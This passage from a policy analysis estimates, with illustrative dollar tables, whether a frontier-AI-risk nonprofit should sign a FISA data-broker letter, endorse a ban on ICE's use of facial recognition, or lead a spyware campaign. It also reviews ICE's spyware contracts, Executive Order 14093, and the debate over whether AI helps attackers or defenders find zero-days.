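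The letter in this example has 15 signers, two of them conservative groups, and makes the same demands as the June letter on Section 702. Congress would receive it while deciding whether to restore that authority.

The chance of winning an ally is small, given how few signers of the March letter also signed the September letter on frontier AI. The board might assume 1 to 5 percent.

If the letter raises the chance of closing the loophole by 0.15 to 0.9 percentage points, each signer's equal share is 0.01 to 0.06 points. The example group adds perhaps half a share, because other signers can already speak about AI. Closing the loophole might do a tenth to a quarter as much to prevent a disaster as a testing law would.

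Republicans have their own reasons to support the cause. In a June debate printed in the Congressional Record, Republican Representative Keith Self called FISA reform his "red line", but he also wanted any reform to include a permanent ban on a central bank digital currency and measures on elections. The example group should check the final text for additions like these.

The June letter, as worded in the Consumer Federation of America's copy, does not conflict with the group's monitoring proposals because it does not restrict legally required reports.

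| Step | Arithmetic | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in allies | 1–5% chance × $50,000–$100,000 | +$500 to +$5,000 |
| What the group adds | 0.005–0.03 points × 10–25% of a testing law's value | +$500 to +$7,500 |
| Partisan cost | 0.1–1% chance × $500,000 | −$500 to −$5,000 |
| Conflict with monitoring proposals | None in this wording | $0 |
| Law and funders | $1,000 of lobbying, with $50,000 left under the limit | $0 |
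| Drift | 5–20% chance of 20–40 hours of follow-up requests | −$100 to −$800 |
| Form: sign-on | 10 hours × $100 | −$1,000 |
| **Total** | Worst case to best case | **−$5,800 to +$10,900** |

The middle of the range is a gain of $2,550, so the group should sign. Private advice would be cheaper, but Congress would not learn from it that a frontier-risk group supports the change. The group can both sign and advise privately. If the new draft repeats the June letter's claim that AI does an investigator's work in seconds, the group can ask the organizers to change "seconds" to "minutes" before anyone signs.

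This answer is easy to reverse. The middle estimate turns negative if the chance of losing Republican cooperation rises above about 1.1 percent, which could happen if the conservative signers withdrew or the organizers added a demand about ICE's budget. The group's name would also add less to a longer list. As the 134th name, the group might add only 0.001 to 0.005 points, worth $100 to $1,250, and the middle estimate would fall to a loss of $775.

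### Endorsing a ban on facial recognition by immigration agents

The ICE Out of Our Faces Act will probably lapse in January, so the group is really deciding whether to endorse its successor. Suppose the new bill has the same text and again has only Democratic sponsors.

The list of endorsers would probably be short, and Democrats who oppose ICE's face scans will soon chair committees. The board might therefore assume a 2 to 8 percent chance of gaining an ally, plus goodwill from the chairs worth $2,000 to $10,000. The endorsement would do very little to help pass the bill, which needs Republican votes in the Senate. The ban would also do little to prevent a disaster from advanced AI.

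The bill's other endorsers make endorsing it look more partisan. Fight for the Future's *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* warns of "data-supercharged fascist witness intimidation". The group's campaigns director, Lia Holland, calls the ICE ban "a great start" and also wants to ban the use of facial recognition by all police, city and state governments, and businesses open to the public. An organization that endorses the bill should expect requests to support those wider bans.

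The bill would not affect the group's own proposals, but it would take face matching away from Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that pursues chip smugglers. So the group might need to explain its endorsement to allies who work on export controls.

| Step | Arithmetic | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in allies | 2–8% chance × $50,000–$100,000, plus $2,000–$10,000 of goodwill | +$3,000 to +$18,000 |
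| What the group adds | 0.001–0.01 points × 1–5% of a testing law's value | +$10 to +$500 |
| Partisan cost | 5–15% chance × $500,000 | −$25,000 to −$75,000 |
| Conflict with monitoring proposals | 0–10 hours of explanation | $0 to −$1,000 |
| Law and funders | $800–$8,000 for trouble with the IRS, plus a 0–1% chance of losing a $2 million grant | −$800 to −$28,000 |
| Drift | 20–50% chance of 40–100 hours of follow-up requests | −$800 to −$5,000 |
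| Form: endorsement | 10–20 hours × $100 | −$1,000 to −$2,000 |
| **Total** | Worst case to best case | **−$107,990 to −$9,100** |

Even the best case is a loss, so the group should decline. If its main concern is that agents rely on a technology nobody has tested in the field, it can instead spend five hours advising the bill's drafters, of either party, on how to write a testing requirement. That costs $500 and doesn't put anyone's name on a list. If the advice supports a particular bill, the $500 counts as lobbying.

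A Republican sponsor would change the answer most. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat introduce a bill that requires a warrant for face scans by any federal agency. The chance of losing Republican cooperation might fall to between 0.5 and 2 percent, and the risk from the IRS and funders to $1,000 at most. The bill would also be more likely to pass and would protect more people, so the group's support might be worth $100 to $3,000. The total then ranges from −$15,900 to +$16,700, with a midpoint of +$400. The board could reasonably vote either way, and its decision should depend on the bill's exact wording.

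### ICE's spyware and the rules on buying it

The third request takes more preparation because ICE has disclosed so little about its spyware. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) describes the agency's only known contract with a spyware maker. In 2024 ICE agreed to pay $2 million for an unspecified product from Paragon Solutions, a company founded in Israel and best known for the no-click spyware Graphite. The Biden administration quickly froze the contract, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025. A procurement notice shows that ICE closed out the contract on January 20, 2026.

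ICE still uses some kind of spyware. On April 1 its departing acting director, Todd Lyons, told Democratic lawmakers that he had approved a tool, which he did not name, for Homeland Security Investigations to use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organizations. Access Now, a digital rights organization, and *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, 2026) both treat the tool as Paragon's. But the Department of Homeland Security denies any current relationship with Paragon or the company that bought it, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). The department would not tell NPR whether agents could still use Paragon's tools through someone else. A campaign that opened by announcing that ICE uses Paragon's Graphite could therefore be wrong.

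Lawsuits have produced few answers. According to 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*, ICE found 673 pages that might be relevant and first released 77, most of them heavily redacted. One readable passage connects Paragon's product to enforcing immigration and customs laws, a much wider purpose than the one Lyons gave. CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* reported that in July Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, was still asking for an explanation.

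The main federal rule is *Executive Order 14093* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in March 2023 and Lyons cited as binding. It forbids agencies to use commercial spyware that they determine poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of misuse by foreigners. One warning sign is that a foreign government has used the same vendor's spyware to intimidate journalists, activists or political figures. A senior official must certify that the product passes. The agency must notify the president's national security adviser, then wait seven days unless the adviser clears it sooner. In extraordinary circumstances the official can waive the prohibition for up to a year.

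An agency that wants Paragon's tool, Graphite, can still certify it under the order, because the agency makes the determination itself. Researchers and Italian prosecutors confirmed that someone had targeted Italian journalists and activists with Graphite, which looks disqualifying. But the order also directs agencies to consider whether the vendor has dealt with the problem, for example by canceling contracts, and the agency can cite Paragon's statement that it ended its contracts with Italy.

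The order also does little to protect Americans from their own government. It does not prohibit spyware inside the United States or mention warrants. A lawyer at EPIC told NPR that the Fourth Amendment already requires agents to get a warrant, but that outsiders have no way to check whether they do. The president can revoke the order at any time. Access Now wants Congress to write it into law and add an explicit ban on domestic use of spyware from vendors linked to abuses.

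Such a law would not cover most of ICE's spending on breaking into phones. Neal (2026), in *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech*, reports a five-year, $96 million contract with Cellebrite, whose systems extract data from phones and tablets. That is 48 times the value of the Paragon contract. The order defines commercial spyware as software for remote access, and that definition would not cover tools that work only on a phone agents already hold.

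American policy has otherwise become friendlier to the industry. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people connected to the spyware maker Intellexa, and a Greek court convicted one of them two months later. NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus, has been on a Commerce Department blacklist since 2021, but its new chairman is President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer. Democratic committee chairs may also find it harder to question contractors. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a November order that lets agencies suspend or debar companies that fail to comply.

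### Who works on spyware, and what AI changes

Several organizations already have the skills that a spyware campaign needs. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab investigates infections and traces them to particular products. Amnesty International's Security Lab does similar technical work and found evidence that Intellexa could remotely reach its customers' systems. Access Now helps victims and lobbies Congress. When Apple warned users in 99 countries in October that they had been spyware targets, it recommended that they contact Access Now (Starks 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*). The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a case much like Access Now's in *Knight Institute Urges Congress to Limit ICE's Access to Spyware Technologies*, and Just Futures Law is suing for the Paragon records.

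Their opponent, NSO, has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020, according to Michigan Public. That is roughly $1.2 million a year, more than three times the example group's whole lobbying limit.

The coalition might still want a frontier-risk group because AI models are getting better at hacking. Spyware depends on zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. An Atlantic Council analysis argues that AI will make zero-days much cheaper to find. It notes that spyware vendors topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days in 2025, ahead of governments such as China's.

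Defenders can use the same models. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a LessWrong post, argues that if defenders find every flaw first, attackers will have none left to use. The best test so far is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations a restricted model to secure their software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that attackers were not using the additional flaws that the participating firms discovered. The number of zero-days in the firms' products did not change.

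Six months is too short to settle the question. Attackers had developed most of those zero-days before the project began, and the firms have only about four a month, or 24 in six months. If AI had prevented a quarter of them, the count would have fallen to 18, but chance alone often moves a count of that size by about five.

The example group could help explain this debate but could not examine a journalist's phone. Its most useful knowledge is about AI companies: which models are good at finding software flaws, which safeguards restrict them, and whether a spyware vendor could get an account. Very few groups working on spyware specialize in this. That knowledge is enough for a good memo but probably not for a campaign.

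### Leading a spyware campaign

Suppose the group leads a campaign to have Congress write the executive order into law. It assigns one analyst for a year and spends another $20,000 to $60,000 on lawyers and the director's time. Leading the campaign would give it a better chance of gaining allies than signing on would, perhaps 10 to 30 percent for each of two organizations.

Suppose also that other groups have the equivalent of 20 to 40 full-time staff working on American spyware rules, and that their combined work raises the chance of such a law by 20 percentage points. A newcomer half as effective as the average staff member then adds 0.25 to 0.5 points.

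The law's value is harder to judge, but Poland offers some evidence. In early December, Polish prosecutors said they had charged nine people over the use of NSO's Pegasus spyware (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Prime Minister Tusk accuses the previous governing party of wiretapping the opposition and says NSO had full access to the results, which NSO has long denied. Spying on opponents is much closer to a seizure of power than scanning faces is. But the party still lost the 2023 election, and spyware is too expensive to use on everyone. An estimate of 2 to 10 percent of a testing law's value seems reasonable.

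Democrats have led most of the recent oversight of government spyware. Representative Lee, for example, wrote to DHS about ICE's Paragon contract and to the Commerce Department about NSO. But Congress also put measures against foreign spyware into the annual defense laws for 2022 and 2023. A campaign about foreign spies could therefore win Republican support that a campaign about ICE would not.

The group's monitoring proposals cause few problems. It wants AI companies to scan for cyber misuse, and those scans could also catch a spyware vendor using a model to find security flaws. But like the face-scan ban, the campaign would take a tool away from Homeland Security Investigations, which is awkward for the group.

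| Step | Arithmetic | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in allies | 2 organizations × 10–30% chance × $50,000–$100,000 | +$10,000 to +$60,000 |
| What the group adds | 0.25–0.5 points × 2–10% of a testing law's value | +$5,000 to +$50,000 |
| Partisan cost | 2–10% chance × $500,000 | −$10,000 to −$50,000 |
| Conflict with monitoring proposals | 0–50 hours of explanation | $0 to −$5,000 |
| Law and funders | 25% tax on up to $70,000 over the lobbying limit | $0 to −$17,500 |
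| Drift | 20–50% chance of six extra months at $100,000 | −$20,000 to −$50,000 |
| Form: campaign | $200,000 + $20,000–$60,000 | −$220,000 to −$260,000 |
| **Total** | Worst case to best case | **−$367,500 to −$140,000** |

The tax applies because an analyst who spent 60 percent of the year lobbying would use $120,000, and the group has only $50,000 left under its limit. The group could avoid the tax by keeping lobbying to a quarter of the analyst's time. The estimate for drift is also slightly too high, since the extra months would achieve something. Neither point changes the answer. The campaign would also exceed the suggested cap of 5 percent of spending, or $200,000.

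A memo is the smallest useful form of help. For $8,000, the group could explain to Access Now and Citizen Lab how spyware vendors might use AI models and what AI companies could do to stop them. If this brings a 2 to 10 percent chance of gaining a new ally, that chance is worth $5,500 by the middle estimate. To justify its cost, the memo must do another $2,500 of good, as much as an ordinary newcomer to spyware policy would do in about five weeks. The group could plausibly do that much in two weeks because it knows the subject unusually well.

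Two changes together could justify the campaign. The first is a funder who pays the full cost with money that would not otherwise go to frontier AI rules. That cuts the middle estimate of the loss from $253,750 to $13,750. The second is a Republican co-sponsor, which might lower the chance of losing Republican cooperation to 1 or 2 percent. With both, the middle estimate is a gain of $8,750. A co-sponsor alone would leave the campaign far too expensive. If the group had to pay for it, a spyware law would have to be worth about three-quarters as much as a testing law to justify the cost.

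### Groups with other profiles

A frontier-risk group that works only with progressives has no Republican cooperation to lose, so the next table leaves out that loss. In this example, the group has also called its main funder and learned that the funder does not object to the endorsement. Everything else is the same.

| Request | Example group, middle estimate | Progressive group, middle estimate |
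|---|---|---|
| Data broker letter with 15 signers | +$2,550 | +$5,300 |
| Data broker letter with 134 signers | −$775 | +$1,975 |
| Endorsement of the ICE ban | −$58,545 | +$1,455 |
| Spyware campaign | −$253,750 | −$223,750 |

The progressive group should sign either letter. It can also endorse the ban, unless a funder objects. A 1 percent chance of losing a $2 million grant would be an expected loss of $20,000, far more than the gain from endorsing. The group should still refuse to lead the spyware campaign, because most of the cost is staff time.

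Organizations can also work on spyware through the British government. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to set standards for commercial hacking tools, and 27 countries have signed its voluntary code for governments. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* that a consultation on a second code, for industry, drew only 68 responses, 27 of them from companies. With so few responses, one well-informed submission stands out more than another signature on a long letter to Congress.

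Suppose a British frontier-risk group spends 40 to 60 hours on a paper for the officials who will put the codes into practice. At the same $100 an hour, the paper costs $4,000 to $6,000. It might have a 2 to 10 percent chance of gaining an ally, and that chance is worth $1,000 to $10,000. The effect on policy might be worth at most $2,000, because governments face no penalty for ignoring their commitments. The net value is between −$5,000 and +$8,000, with a midpoint of +$1,500, so the paper is worth writing if the trustees can connect it to the charity's purposes.

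The views of its potential allies could reverse that answer. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the process moves governments toward an "embrace of use" and brings in civil society at the last minute. A British group could therefore offend the people it hoped to impress. Before starting, it should ask Access Now and the Spyware Coordination Group, whose *Civil Society Open Letter in Response to Recent Spyware Abuse Cases* (2025) asked EU institutions to act, whether they would welcome the paper.
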